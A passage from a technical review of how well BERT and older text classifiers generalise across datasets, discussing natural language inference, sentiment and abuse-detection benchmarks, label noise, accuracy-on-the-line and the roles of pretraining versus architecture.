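| SNLI | MultiNLI | 55.7 | 59.2 | 64.2 | 75.5 |
| SNLI | SICK | 54.5 | 54.3 | 56.7 | 56.9 |
| MultiNLI | MultiNLI | 73.1 | 76.8 | 80.2 | 84.0 |
| MultiNLI | SNLI | 63.8 | 66.4 | 69.1 | 80.4 |
| MultiNLI | SICK | 54.1 | 47.9 | 51.4 | 55.0 |

BERT scores higher than ESIM and has a smaller drop when trained on SNLI and tested on MultiNLI, or the reverse. When both are trained on SNLI, BERT leads by 2.4 points on SNLI and 16.3 on MultiNLI. When both are trained on MultiNLI, it leads by 7.2 points on MultiNLI and 14.0 on SNLI. Its average drop over the two directions is 9.3 points, about half of ESIM's 19.6. ESIM also matches words across the two sentences, so that ability doesn't explain BERT's advantage. Adding ELMo's pretrained vectors improved ESIM's score on the target dataset, but it remained well below BERT's.

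On SICK, most of that advantage disappears. BERT still scores highest, but by less than a point. It loses more points than the LSTM between MultiNLI and SICK (29.0 against 19.0), mainly because it started higher. SNLI and MultiNLI share a collection method and nearly identical annotator instructions, while SICK seems to use a narrower, more strictly logical notion of contradiction. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis conclude that pretrained language models help when the datasets are similar enough. The advantage is also limited on Yelp, where the data changes so little that older models lose few points.

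### What happens when the training labels are wrong

*Pretrained Transformers Do not Always Improve Robustness* (Mishra, Sachdeva and Baral, 2022) appears to contradict these results. Mishra and colleagues used ten of the same models and the same two film-review datasets as the 2020 paper, but changed the training labels instead of training on one dataset and testing on the other. They randomly reversed 0%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of the labels, so that favourable reviews were labelled unfavourable and vice versa, and left the evaluation data unchanged.

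Their summary table gives these accuracies:

| Share of labels reversed | Convolutional | LSTM | Simple models | Transformers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 84.3 | 86.3 | 82.0 | 94.3 |
| 30% | 67.8 | 82.9 | 75.4 | 80.4 |

With 30% of labels reversed, the LSTMs lost 3.3 points and overtook the transformers, which lost 13.9. However, these losses compare the best model in each group at each noise level, so the transformers' drop is from RoBERTa's 94.3 to BERT Base's 80.4. In the breakdown behind this table, RoBERTa itself fell to 69.8. In another table, which lists the maximum accuracy each model reached, RoBERTa scored 88.7 and BERT Large 88.0 at the same noise level, ahead of every older model. The two tables differ on which models were most accurate, but in both the transformers lost more points than the LSTMs.

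Mishra and colleagues ranked the models with a measure that divides each change in the share of reversed labels by the resulting change in accuracy. A model whose accuracy barely changes gets a high score, however low that accuracy is. The LSTMs scored 245, the simple models 136, the transformers 110 and the convolutional networks 87. The highest-scoring individual model was an average of word2vec vectors, which was 80.8% accurate with clean labels and 80.5% with 30% reversed. Like the generalisation gap, this measure can rank a crude model first. It doesn't favour older models as a group, though, since the convolutional networks came last.

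The experiment tests whether a model can learn from bad labels, which is weak evidence of how it will do on someone else's dataset. Wang and colleagues, in their survey of robustness, discuss tampering with training data alongside deliberate attacks, and treat newly collected datasets for the same task as natural shifts. They add that few researchers have studied whether robustness to artificial changes carries over to natural ones, and that in computer vision it may carry over little or not at all.

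Label noise could still matter in a cross-dataset test if the source dataset contains many labelling mistakes. But real annotators' mistakes are rarely random, as the labels on African American English in the Davidson dataset showed. Mishra and colleagues acknowledge that real noise can be more complex than reversed labels.

### Larger benchmarks since 2020

Later benchmarks cover more tasks and harder distribution shifts, so they can test the 2020 ranking among transformers. They can't test whether transformers outperform the older models, because they leave out the SVMs, LSTMs and convolutional networks.

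Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *GLUE-X*, started from GLUE, a standard collection of language tasks. They fine-tuned 19 pretrained models on the training data for eight of its tasks and tested them on 15 other datasets with matching labels. All the models did worse on the new data, with an average loss of about 20% of the original score. The table shows the models from 2020 and the overall winner, ELECTRA-large, another pretrained transformer:

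| | Average score on source datasets | Average score on target datasets | Loss as a share of source score |
|---|---|---|---|
| ELECTRA-large | 89.2 | 74.6 | 16.3% |
| RoBERTa-large | 87.8 | 71.6 | 18.5% |
| BERT-large | 83.3 | 65.8 | 21.0% |
| BERT-base | 82.1 | 64.1 | 21.9% |
| DistilBERT | 80.2 | 61.9 | 22.8% |

The main ranking from 2020 largely held. RoBERTa-large beat both versions of BERT on the target data in all eight tasks, and DistilBERT finished below BERT-base in all eight. But the best model varied by task and was not always RoBERTa. On the target data for one paraphrase task, T5-small (61 million parameters) scored 71.6, while RoBERTa-large (355 million) scored 65.2.

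The size of the drop depended on the task. BERT-base fell only from 92.9 on SST-2 to 89.4 on four other sets of reviews, which is close to the 2020 result for film reviews. When judging whether sentences were grammatical, it fell from 59.8 to 17.7 on questions adapted from school English exams. Even ELECTRA-large fell from 74.3 to 37.9 on that test. Yang and colleagues also asked people to label samples of the target data after seeing a few source examples. They averaged 80.1, compared with 87.1 for people on the original tasks, so some of the models' losses probably come from harder or less clearly defined test data.

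Small drops in the 2020 study may also reflect easy tests. In *Revisiting Out-of-distribution Robustness in NLP*, Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2023) argue that earlier studies commonly used distribution shifts that were too easy, and their survey of those studies includes the 2020 review tests. They built BOSS, a benchmark of 20 datasets in five tasks, and chose test datasets that differed clearly from the training dataset and from one another. A T5 model fine-tuned to sort Amazon reviews into positive, neutral and negative was 90.9% accurate on Amazon, but 75.2% on SST, 49.9% on the SemEval tweets and 47.4% on DynaSent, a benchmark built to be hard for existing models. Random guessing would score about 33%.

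Performance dropped similarly on the other tasks in BOSS. A T5 model that scored 87.2 on detecting toxic comments scored between 57.5 and 68.8 on three other toxicity datasets. In natural language inference, accuracy fell from 89.4% on MNLI to 37.1% on a dataset of legal contracts. Pretrained transformers can therefore lose far more than a few points on new data. Yuan and colleagues did not test an LSTM, so their results don't show whether one would have lost more.

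Large drops also appear in argument mining, the task of finding sentences that make an argument. Feger, Boland and Dietze (2025), in *Limited Generalizability in Argument Mining*, tested BERT, RoBERTa, DistilBERT and WRAP on 17 datasets with about 345,000 sentences. All four transformers did well on familiar datasets and markedly worse on others. WRAP generally did slightly better than the rest. It has an extra stage of pretraining that trains it to distinguish inference from information, two components of arguments.

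Rankings based on one or two target datasets may not hold on others. Boglioni, Sgobbi and colleagues (2025), in *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?*, fine-tuned two newer families of language models, OPT and OLMo2, on 128 examples from SNLI or MNLI and tested them on seven other datasets. After training on SNLI, the largest OPT model scored higher than the largest OLMo2 model on MNLI (86.0% to 84.1%) and on SciTail, a set of science questions (76.8% to 60.7%). OLMo2 scored higher on the other five, including PAWS, whose sentence pairs share many words. There it scored 69.6%, while OPT scored 49.7%, about the same as guessing between two labels.

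Boglioni and colleagues also tracked each model's scores during fine-tuning and removed the part of its target scores that its source score could predict. The remainders on different targets were sometimes positively correlated and sometimes negatively correlated, with no consistent pattern across models. A comparison between BERT and an LSTM on a single target dataset could therefore mislead, because the result might not hold on another target. The 2020 results are more convincing because the transformers led on several tasks, but most of those tasks had only a few closely related test sets.

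## Must a classifier do well on its own dataset before it can do well on others?

A classifier usually needs a reasonable score on its source dataset to do well on another, because if it learns little from the source it has little to apply elsewhere. But a reasonable source score isn't enough, since classifiers with almost identical source scores can differ by tens of points on a target dataset, and sometimes the one with the higher source score does worse. In some tasks, though not in abuse detection, BERT's lead on new data is larger than its source scores would suggest.

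### The study of 1,698 classifiers

The best-known evidence that a classifier must first do well on its own dataset comes from Fortuna, Soler-Company and Wanner (2021), in *How well do hate speech, toxicity, abusive and offensive language classification models generalize...?* They took nine public English datasets and standardised the labels so that categories such as "toxic", "abusive", "offensive" and "hate speech" could be compared across datasets. They then trained BERT, ALBERT, fastText and SVM classifiers and tested them both on the datasets they were trained on and on the others.

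To find out which classifiers transfer well, they trained a random forest to predict the performance of 1,698 binary classifiers from features of the models and datasets. The classifiers comprised 450 BERT, 450 ALBERT, 450 fastText and 348 SVM models.

A random forest is a collection of decision trees, each of which predicts a number by sorting cases into groups through a series of yes-or-no splits. A tree for this task might, for example, first separate classifiers with a source F1 above 0.75 from the rest, then separate targets with many unfamiliar words from targets with few. The tree's prediction for a new classifier is the average score of the training cases in its group. The algorithm that builds the tree chooses each split to make the scores within the resulting groups as similar as possible.

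A single tree easily fits chance patterns in its data. A random forest therefore averages the predictions of many trees, each built from a random resample of the cases, with only a random selection of features available at each split. Feature importance measures how much the predictions depend on one feature. One common method shuffles that feature's values, for example by giving each classifier another classifier's source score, and records how much worse the predictions become. Another adds up how much the splits on that feature reduced the spread of scores within groups.

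From this analysis, Fortuna and colleagues concluded that a model must perform well on its own dataset to generalise well. They found other factors just as important, including the categories in the source and target datasets and the percentage of out-of-domain vocabulary (roughly, the share of the target's words that are new to the classifier). "Toxic", "abusive" and "offensive" worked better as training categories than "hate speech", probably because swear words and insults mark the broader categories in most datasets, while hate speech depends more on who is being attacked and on each dataset's definition.

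In *Towards Weakly-Supervised Hate Speech Classification Across Datasets*, Jin, Wanner and colleagues (2023) summarise the 2021 results as showing that transformers have more potential to generalise, probably because of the amount of text they process in pretraining. They add that inconsistent class definitions hinder this. Their own experiments show how such inconsistencies can remain even after the labels have been matched. To compare two datasets, they mapped posts about women and posts about LGBT people in one dataset to the single category "sexist" in the other. A classifier that had learned only about hostility to women would then lose points for missing homophobia.

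### What feature importance can and can't show

Feature importance shows that source scores help to predict target scores, but not that a good source score is necessary for a good target score, or that raising the source score would raise the target score.

Suppose that 60 of 100 classifiers do well on their source dataset, and 30 of those also do well on a target dataset. Of the 40 that do badly on the source, only two do well on the target. The source score is then a very useful predictor, because 50% of the classifiers with a good source score succeed on the target, compared with 5% of the rest. But a good source score isn't sufficient, since half of the classifiers that have one fail on the target. It isn't strictly necessary either, because two classifiers succeed without one.

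Even if a classifier's score on its own dataset predicts its scores on others, that doesn't show that one causes the other. Clear, consistent labels could raise both, because they make the held-out examples easier to label correctly and help the classifier learn something that applies to other datasets. Raising the source score in another way might not help at all. For example, a classifier that learns the style of the two prolific authors in the Waseem dataset improves its score only on that dataset.

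Importance is also hard to divide between related features. BERT tends to have higher source scores than an SVM, so the source score partly reflects which model produced it. Even if a forest's predictions depend much more on source scores than on model type, the choice of model may still matter a great deal, because it affects the source score. The number of cases can also mislead, because all 1,698 classifiers come from the same nine datasets and the quirks of one dataset can affect hundreds of cases.

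In the BERT results that Swamy and colleagues published, a high score on the training dataset was neither necessary nor sufficient for a high score on another dataset. BERT trained on the Waseem and Hovy data scored 87.6 on that dataset but only 53.0 on Davidson's. BERT trained on OLID scored only 77.4 on OLID but 91.6 on Founta. The model trained on Davidson's data also scored 91.6 on Founta, although its score on its own dataset was much higher, at 93.5.

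Founta is an easy target on which even a weak classifier can score well, so the second counterexample needs checking on harder datasets. The OLID and Founta models were both tested on the Waseem and Hovy data and on Davidson's. Each averaged about 68 across the two, although the Founta model had scored 16 points higher on its own dataset than the OLID model had on OLID.

Whether the OLID model breaks the rule depends on what "well" means. A score of 77.4 is low compared with scores on the other datasets, but none of the four models scored higher on OLID. In her doctoral thesis, *Re-thinking large scale hate speech identification*, Teixeira Fortuna (2023), the 2021 study's first author, argues that standard performance measures suit hate speech poorly because it is so subjective and dependent on context. On this view, a high score on the source dataset partly reflects agreement with one group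 of annotators, which may be of little use on a dataset labelled by another group.

A fairer test of the precondition keeps the source and target datasets fixed and changes only the classifier.

### Accuracy on the line

In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) trained more than 3,000 models on image tasks and compared each model's accuracy on the source data with its accuracy on new data. Plotting one accuracy against the other put the models almost exactly on a straight line for many pairs of datasets. Earlier theory had only limited the gap between the two accuracies, so models with equal accuracy on the source data could in principle have differed widely on new data.

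Source accuracy accounted for 99.7% of the variation in accuracy on a newly collected version of CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten categories, across 1,060 models trained on the original. The figure was 99.6% for 219 models trained on ImageNet and tested on its replication, and 98.4% for models tested on satellite images from later years. The models ranged from nearest-neighbour classifiers and random forests to modern neural networks. Changing a model's settings, training it for longer or giving it more source data did not change the linear relationship between the two accuracies.

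These figures apply after a probit transformation, which converts each accuracy into a position on the normal curve, so 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1 and 97.7% becomes about 2. The transformation stretches the scale near 100%, where a gain of one point removes a larger share of the remaining errors.

The line provides a baseline for effective robustness, a measure that Taori and colleagues introduced in 2020. For a classifier f, it is

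effective robustness(f) = A_target(f) − β(A_source(f))

where A is accuracy and β gives the target accuracy that ordinary models with the same source accuracy achieve. With a straight line on the probit scale, the baseline is

β(x) = Φ(a × Φ⁻¹(x) + b)

Here Φ⁻¹ is the probit transformation, Φ is its inverse, and a and b are the slope and intercept of the line. With a = 0.7 and b = 0, for example, a source accuracy of 90% predicts a target accuracy of 81.5%. A classifier that scored 90% on the source and 86% on the target would have an effective robustness of 4.5 points. A classifier that scored 95% on the source and 87.5% on the target would have a higher target score but no effective robustness, because the line predicts 87.5%.

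Miller and colleagues offer a simple theory of why such lines occur, in which the examples of two classes form two round clouds of points in d dimensions. Moving to the target data multiplies the distance between the clouds' centres by α and their spread by γ, and shifts the centres in a random direction. They proved that a linear classifier chosen without knowledge of that direction will probably fall close to a line with slope α/γ. The possible deviation from the line shrinks in proportion to 1/√d, because in many dimensions a random direction is almost certain to be nearly perpendicular to any one classifier's weight vector.

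Pretraining can still help under this theory. If the pretraining data contain information about the direction of the shift, the classifier is no longer independent of that direction and can score above the line. In experiments, image models pretrained on ImageNet scored higher on both source and target data. On CIFAR-10 and satellite images they stayed on the line, so their better source scores fully accounted for their better target scores. On photographs of wild animals from new camera locations, they followed a different line. Miller and colleagues suggest that ImageNet's varied camera angles may have helped with the animal photographs, whereas satellite images are all taken from directly overhead.

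Classifiers do not always fall on one rising line, even for images. If they did, a good source score would be a precondition for a good target score. On Camelyon17, which contains tissue samples from different hospitals, models with 95% source accuracy scored anywhere from about 50% to 95% on samples from a new hospital. For text, Miller and colleagues cite the question-answering dataset SQuAD, where models had followed a line when tested on new versions of the dataset. But a version built to match the original is a much milder change than moving from one abuse dataset to another.

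### BERT and an LSTM with the same source score

The simplest way to check whether BERT's advantage comes only from higher accuracy on the source dataset is to compare it with an older model that does about as well there. In the film-review results of Hendrycks and colleagues, an LSTM with GloVe vectors and BERT Base, both trained on IMDb, had similar accuracy on IMDb (91.3% and 91.8%), but BERT was 7.7 points more accurate on SST-2 (87.6% to 79.9%).

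The effective robustness formula requires a baseline, but the older models don't provide a usable one here. Across all seven, the correlation between IMDb and SST-2 accuracy is about 0.25, so IMDb accuracy accounts for only 6% of the variation in SST-2 accuracy. The LSTM with word2vec vectors scored higher than a plain average of GloVe vectors on IMDb (89.9% against 83.5%) but lower on SST-2 (63.7% against 77.5%). A line fitted to all seven models would predict 77.7% for BERT Base on SST-2. Without the word2vec LSTM, the correlation rises to 0.67 and the prediction to 81.5%. BERT's effective robustness would therefore be 9.9 points with that LSTM included and 6.1 without it.

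The direct comparison doesn't need a line, but only part of BERT's 7.7-point lead in it comes from better transfer. SST-2 separates the two models more than IMDb does, even when both train on SST-2. BERT Base then scores 91.9% and the LSTM 87.4%. That 4.5-point gap exists without any change of dataset, which leaves 3.2 points for better transfer. SST-2 may separate the models more because long IMDb reviews contain so many clues that a weaker model can do nearly as well as BERT, while a short SST-2 review may offer only one.

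In the opposite direction, from SST-2 to IMDb, source accuracy explains much more of the variation in target accuracy. The correlation among the seven older models is about 0.83, and a line fitted to them predicts 85% to 86% for BERT Base on IMDb, depending on whether the accuracies are plain or probit-scaled. BERT Base scored 87.5%, so its effective robustness is about two points, which is roughly how far the older models typically fall from the line. Even this estimate requires extending the line, because no older model scored above 87.5% on SST-2 and BERT Base scored 91.9%.

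Hendrycks and colleagues call pretrained models' higher accuracy a "flawed explanation" for how well they generalise, because higher accuracy doesn't directly lead to smaller drops between datasets. The film review results support this argument more in one direction of transfer than in the other. The natural language inference results support it more strongly. In Talman and Chatzikyriakidis's tests, BERT's lead over ESIM was much larger on the new dataset than on the source dataset. In Pamungkas and colleagues' misogyny study, however, BERT's lead over the SVM was slightly smaller on the target datasets than on the source, so a better source score could account for its whole advantage.

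### Matching the scores by training on less data

Two models rarely have exactly the same score on the source dataset, but experimenters can create matches by varying the amount of training data. A stronger model trained on fewer examples can have the same source score as a weaker one trained on more. Liu, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *Are Sample-Efficient NLP Models More Robust?*, trained each model on source samples of different sizes and interpolated between the results to estimate its target score at any given source score. Of two models with the same source score, the one with the higher target score has more effective robustness.

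One study tested whether models that need fewer labelled examples to reach a given source score also do better on other datasets. This is plausible because a classifier that sees fewer source examples has less chance to learn their peculiarities. The experiments covered 14 datasets in natural language inference, sentiment analysis and question answering, and three ways of making a model learn from fewer examples.

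The first was to make the model larger. The experimenters compared five versions of BERT, with between two and 24 layers. Larger versions needed fewer examples in all three tasks, but at equal source scores they did better on the target datasets only in sentiment analysis, and there only on average. When models were trained on SST-2 and tested on IMDb, the larger versions had higher source scores but no higher target scores, so their effective robustness was lower. Liu and colleagues' explanation is that IMDb reviews are long, and larger models are no better at handling texts longer than those they were trained on.

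The second was to pretrain on more text. RoBERTa was pretrained on 10 million, 100 million and 1 billion tokens, and the versions pretrained on more text needed fewer labelled examples. More pretraining text also improved average effective robustness in natural language inference and sentiment analysis, but not in question answering.

The third was to rephrase the task as a fill-in-the-blank sentence, which resembles BERT's pretraining. This improved average effective robustness only when labelled examples were scarce. The benefit essentially disappeared by about 1,000 examples in natural language inference and about 130 in sentiment analysis. BERT could also answer the fill-in-the-blank version with no labelled examples, so it could not have learned anything peculiar to the source dataset. Its results were still no better than the trend for models trained on some examples.

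These experiments compare pretrained transformers with one another, so they can't measure BERT's advantage over an LSTM. They show that a change that improves source scores can improve target scores more than expected in one task but not in another.

### A hundred copies of BERT

Two classifiers with the same source score can differ even when they share the same design, pretraining and labelled data. McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, fine-tuned BERT 100 times on MNLI, varying only the random starting weights of the new classification layer and the order of the training examples. All 100 models scored between 83.6% and 84.8% on MNLI, and any two gave the same answer to 93.1% of the examples on average.

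McCoy and colleagues then tested the models on HANS, a dataset built to expose shortcuts in natural language inference. One shortcut is to assume that a sentence follows from another if all its words appear there. This fails when subject and object change places. For example, "the doctor visited the lawyer" does not imply "the lawyer visited the doctor". On such pairs, accuracy ranged from 0% to 66.2%. Guessing would give 50%, so some models followed the shortcut every time, and the best did only modestly better than chance.

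The shortcut causes few errors on MNLI, because in most pairs that share many words, one sentence does follow from the other. A model that uses sentence structure and one that mostly counts shared words can therefore get similar MNLI scores. According to *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023), later work by Juneja and colleagues found that the 100 models fall into two groups that match this difference. Each group occupies its own low-error region in the space of possible weights, with a barrier of higher error between them.

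HANS exaggerates the problem, because it was designed around the shortcuts, and performance was reasonably consistent across runs in five of its six main categories. An ordinary target dataset mixes easy and difficult cases, so the differences between runs should usually be smaller. The experiment still weakens any comparison based on one run of each model. Two runs of BERT could differ on a target dataset by chance, and a table with one score per model, like the one for film reviews, doesn't show how large that difference might be.

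### When a higher source score goes with a lower target score

In the HANS experiment, the source score was nearly constant while the target score varied. The two scores can also move in opposite directions. *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets* (Teney, Oh and colleagues, 2022) reports this pattern on Camelyon17 and on four of five other datasets, including WildTime-arXiv, which tests classifiers of research papers on papers from a later period. Within a single training run, the classifier did best on source data and on target data at different points.

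Teney and colleagues explain the pattern with spurious correlations. They proved for a simple linear model that adding one spurious feature can reduce the error on source data while increasing it on target data. In a hypothetical example, a classifier that relies only on abusive language might score 80% on both datasets. If it also learns which users post most of the abuse in the source dataset, it might score 90% there and 70% on the target. Among classifiers that differ only in how much they rely on user identity, the one that scores highest on the source would score lowest on the target.

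Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy on the wrong line*, show that labelling errors can have a similar effect. When the data also has many irrelevant features, these errors can turn a positive correlation between source and target accuracy into a negative one. Abuse datasets are likely to have both, since annotators often disagree and most words in a post have nothing to do with whether it is abusive.

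In *Why AI-Generated Text Detection Fails*, Pudasaini, Lillis and colleagues (2026) trained classifiers to detect AI-written text using 30 measurable properties, such as vocabulary, reading ease and punctuation. The classifiers reached an F1 of 0.97 on the PAN-CLEF dataset and 0.80 on COLING, but did much worse when the type of text or the AI system that wrote it changed. The human texts in PAN-CLEF came largely from fiction, while those in COLING came from sources such as Wikipedia and Reddit.

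Pudasaini and colleagues used SHAP to measure how much each feature contributed to each of the classifiers' predictions. The most influential features differed markedly between the two datasets. The features that best separated human from AI text within a dataset were also the most sensitive to changes in subject, formatting and length. A developer who picks features by their usefulness on the source dataset may therefore pick those least likely to work elsewhere. These classifiers used hand-designed features without a pretrained transformer, so the study doesn't show how strongly the same trade-off would affect BERT.

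No one knows how often source and target scores move in opposite directions. Teney and colleagues expect a positive correlation when the datasets differ only slightly and a negative one when more of the useful features become misleading. With the most extreme changes, no classifier does well on the target, whatever its source score. They cite earlier experiments by Gokhale and colleagues that fit this pattern. Source and target scores rose together in question answering, where the datasets were fairly similar, but moved in opposite directions on three harder tests of natural language inference.

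### Choosing models by source score can hide the exceptions

Teney and colleagues argue that earlier researchers missed inverse correlations partly because of how they chose their models. On Camelyon17, Teney's team retrained the last layer of ten pretrained networks for one to ten passes through the data. Within almost every network, target accuracy tended to fall as source accuracy rose. When they kept only the classifiers trained for ten passes and plotted all ten networks together, the trend disappeared. The points formed a vertical line, with similar source accuracy and widely varying target accuracy.

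Many cross-dataset studies make a similar selection. *Deep Learning for Hate Speech Detection* (2022) describes a comparison that ran the cross-dataset test only on models with very good source scores, because weaker ones were "expected to perform poorly". This saves computing time, but it assumes that a model must do well on its own dataset first and excludes the models that could have disproved that. *LLMs and Finetuning* (2023) lists the importance of source performance among the field's earlier findings.

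A milder form of the same selection affects the comparisons of BERT with older models. Hendrycks and colleagues tuned every model for its source score, and Liu and colleagues did the same at each sample size. This is the right way to measure what a user without labelled target data would get, but it doesn't show whether another version of the LSTM or of BERT, with a slightly lower source score, would have done better on the target. Pretrained models may be especially affected. Teney and colleagues cite work by Andreassen and colleagues in which pretrained models rose above the accuracy line early in fine-tuning and fell back to it by the end, so a version of BERT saved at its best source score may already have lost some of its effective robustness.

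## Does the advantage come from the transformer, from pretraining, or from broad pretraining data?

Most of BERT's advantage comes from pretraining. The transformer design adds much less when a classifier reads one text at a time, though it helps in tasks that compare two texts. Models pretrained on more and broader text tend to score higher on new datasets, but it is hard to separate the effect of breadth from that of quantity.

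The evidence for the three factors is uneven. One study compared the same network with and without pretraining on other datasets, but those datasets were built to expose reliance on shortcuts. RoBERTa, which was pretrained on broader text than BERT, has beaten it on many ordinary target datasets, but the two models also differ in other ways. The evidence on the transformer design is mostly indirect, because nearly all the controlled comparisons train and test on the same dataset.

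Comparing BERT with an LSTM that uses GloVe vectors can't separate the three factors, because the two models differ in all of them.

### Giving a convolutional network the same pretraining

One way to isolate the effect of the transformer design is to give a different kind of network the same pretraining. Tay, Dehghani and colleagues (2021) did this in *Are Pre-trained Convolutions Better than Pre-trained Transformers?* They replaced most of the attention layers in the transformer T5, which mix information from all the words in a text, with convolutions. They tried three types of convolution, including a dilated type whose windows widened from four tokens in the first layers to 31 in the last.

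All the models had about 230 million parameters and the same pretraining task, which was to restore missing stretches of text from C4, a large collection of web pages. Pretraining covered about 34 billion tokens. The experimenters then fine-tuned each model on seven classification datasets, and also trained a version from random weights on the same labels. These are the accuracies for the transformer and the dilated network:

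| | Transformer, random weights | Dilated, random weights | Transformer, pretrained | Dilated, pretrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Civil Comments (toxicity) | 77.2 | 79.9 | 81.2 | 81.7 |
| Wiki Toxic (toxicity) | 91.9 | 92.3 | 91.5 | 93.8 |
| IMDb (film reviews) | 84.8 | 85.8 | 94.2 | 93.9 |
| SST-2 (film reviews) | 78.4 | 79.0 | 92.1 | 92.1 |
| Sentiment140 (tweets) | 58.8 | 55.6 | 61.7 | 62.9 |
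| TREC (types of question) | 78.0 | 79.6 | 93.6 | 94.2 |
| AG News (news topics) | 84.3 | 81.2 | 93.5 | 93.3 |

On SST-2, pretraining raised the transformer's score from 78.44% to 92.09% and the dilated network's from 79.01% to 92.09%. Across all seven datasets, pretraining added an average of 7.7 points to the transformer and 8.3 to the dilated network. After pretraining, the dilated network scored only 0.6 points higher than the transformer on average.

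Pretraining did much less for toxicity detection. It raised the transformer's score by 3.9 points on Civil Comments and lowered it by half a point on Wiki Toxic. The amount of labelled data may explain this. Pretraining helped least on Civil Comments, Wiki Toxic and Sentiment140, which each have more than half a million training examples. The other four datasets have between 4,500 and 120,000. Most abuse datasets in cross-dataset studies are closer in size to those four.

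Tay and colleagues report that pretrained convolutions beat the pretrained transformer on six of the seven datasets. However, that count compares the best of three convolutional networks with a single transformer, and some of the margins are tiny. Sentiment140 has only 359 test tweets, so the dilated network's lead there is about four tweets. It is safer to conclude that the two designs did about equally well. The convolutional networks also kept most of the transformer's other parts, including the attention linking its output stage to its input stage, so they are not pretrained versions of the older convolutional classifiers.

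For each of the seven results, the models were trained and tested on the same dataset. The only test on a different kind of data used COGS, which trains a model to translate sentences into logical formulas and then tests it on new combinations of familiar words. Both designs scored 95% on ordinary test sentences. On the new combinations, the transformer scored 77.5% and the convolutional network 76.9%. This suggests that the transformer design has no particular advantage in generalising, but COGS isn't a classification task.

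### Tasks that compare two texts

The transformer has a clear advantage in natural language inference. Tay and colleagues' pretrained convolutional networks reached about 75% accuracy on MNLI, compared with about 84% for transformers. A convolution with a narrow window can't easily match a word in the first sentence with a word in the second. Adding a single layer of attention between the sentences raised the convolutional network's accuracy to about 83%, so attention, one component of the transformer, accounts for nearly all of the difference.

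Wang, Yan and colleagues (2022) found a similar pattern in *Pretraining Without Attention*. They replaced BERT's attention with state-space layers, which pass information along the text in both directions by a fixed rule and never compare pairs of words directly. They also built a version with gating, in which the network multiplies the forward and backward signals together. All the models had about 350 million parameters and pretrained on the same 11 billion tokens. These are some of their scores on the GLUE tasks:

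| | SST-2 (one text) | MNLI (two texts) | RTE (two texts) | Average of eight tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, with attention | 91.5 | 82.7 | 76.8 | 83.3 |
| State-space layers | 91.6 | 78.4 | 60.5 | 77.2 |
| State-space layers with gating | 92.8 | 82.6 | 73.8 | 83.3 |

Removing attention did not lower the score on film reviews. On RTE, a small inference dataset, it lowered the score by 16 points, and gating recovered most of them. After pretraining on 29 billion tokens, BERT and the gated model again had the same score, 84.8. Attention therefore helps with comparing sentences, but it isn't the only mechanism that works.

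LSTMs do worse than these newer alternatives. *Practical Text Classification With Large Pre-Trained Language Models* (2018) compares an LSTM variant with a transformer, both pretrained on the same 40GB of text and then fine-tuned to classify sentiment and emotion. The transformer generally did better, especially when a text could express several emotions. A model's design can therefore matter for single texts too, at least when the alternative is an LSTM.

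More recent comparisons are mostly between transformers. In *ModernBERT or DeBERTaV3?*, Antoun, Sagot and Seddah (2025) compared three generations of BERT-like models that had all pretrained on the same 275 billion tokens of French text. The newest design, ModernBERT, had appeared to beat the older DeBERTaV3 in earlier tests, but its developers had not disclosed their pretraining data. With the data held constant, DeBERTaV3 won:

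| | Amazon reviews | Paraphrases | Natural language inference |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa design | 95.1 | 92.0 | 81.8 |
| DeBERTaV3 design | 95.6 | 93.1 | 84.8 |
| ModernBERT design | 95.2 | 92.8 | 83.3 |

The three models' scores differ by at most 0.6 points on reviews but by up to 3.1 points on inference, so the design again matters more for pairs of sentences. These differences also include the effect of the pretraining task, since DeBERTaV3 learns to spot words that another network has replaced, while the other two learn to fill in missing words.

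Transformers also differ in whether they read in both directions, like BERT and other encoders, or only from left to right, like the decoders behind most chatbots. *Seq vs Seq* (2025) reports that encoders beat matching decoders on MNLI at every size tested. *Should We Still Pretrain Encoders with Masked Language Modeling?* (2025) compares next-word prediction with fill-in-the-blank training, which uses context from both directions, on equal amounts of data. It reports that fill-in-the-blank training is still essential for the best results, but that starting with next-word prediction and then switching to fill-in-the-blank training worked better than continuing with fill-in-the-blank training alone.

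These differences look small beside the effect of large-scale pretraining. *What Makes Decoder-Based Sentence Embeddings Strong?* (2026) compares models that turn sentences into vectors. With the same training data and random starting weights, two decoder designs finished 1.0 and 1.9 points behind an encoder. Decoders that were already pretrained at large scale did substantially better than those starting from random weights. None of these recent studies fine-tuned a classifier on one dataset and tested it on another.

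### Two pretrained designs on new datasets

In *Weakly-Supervised Deep Learning for Domain Invariant Sentiment Classification*, Kayal, Singh and Goyal (2019) compared BERT with ELMo, the pretrained LSTM that had trailed a GloVe-based LSTM on three of four abuse datasets. They trained both models on six sets of sentences labelled as positive or negative and tested every model on every set.

BERT scored higher in 28 of the 30 transfers. Both exceptions were tests on sentences from scientific papers, where the published figures look unreliable. BERT's F1 there is 0.867 for three models whose accuracies are 50.8%, 55.0% and 65.8%. Without that dataset, the average accuracies are:

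| | ELMo | BERT |
|---|---|---|
| Source dataset | 82.5 | 91.4 |
| Target dataset | 75.7 | 86.2 |
| Average drop | 6.8 | 5.2 |

BERT led ELMo by 8.9 points on the source datasets and 10.5 on the targets, so most of its lead on the targets was already present on the source datasets. Four of the five test sets had only about 150 sentences, so the extra 1.6 points are weak evidence that BERT generalises better across datasets. The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of the transformer, because BERT and ELMo differ in size, pretraining text and pretraining task as well.

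### The same network with and without pretraining

The cleanest test of pretraining compares the same network with and without it. In *An Empirical Study on Robustness to Spurious Correlations using Pre-trained Language Models*, Tu, Lalwani and colleagues (2020) trained BERT Base from random weights on labelled data and compared it with the usual pretrained version. They averaged every model's results over five runs with different random seeds.

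They used two pairs of datasets. Models trained on MNLI took a second test on HANS, where sharing words doesn't guarantee that one sentence follows from another. Models trained on QQP, which contains pairs of questions from the website Quora, took a second test on PAWS. Its pairs contain the same words in different orders, much like "flights from Paris to Rome" and "flights from Rome to Paris", and a classifier must decide whether they mean the same thing. The accuracies were:

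| | MNLI | HANS | QQP | PAWS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
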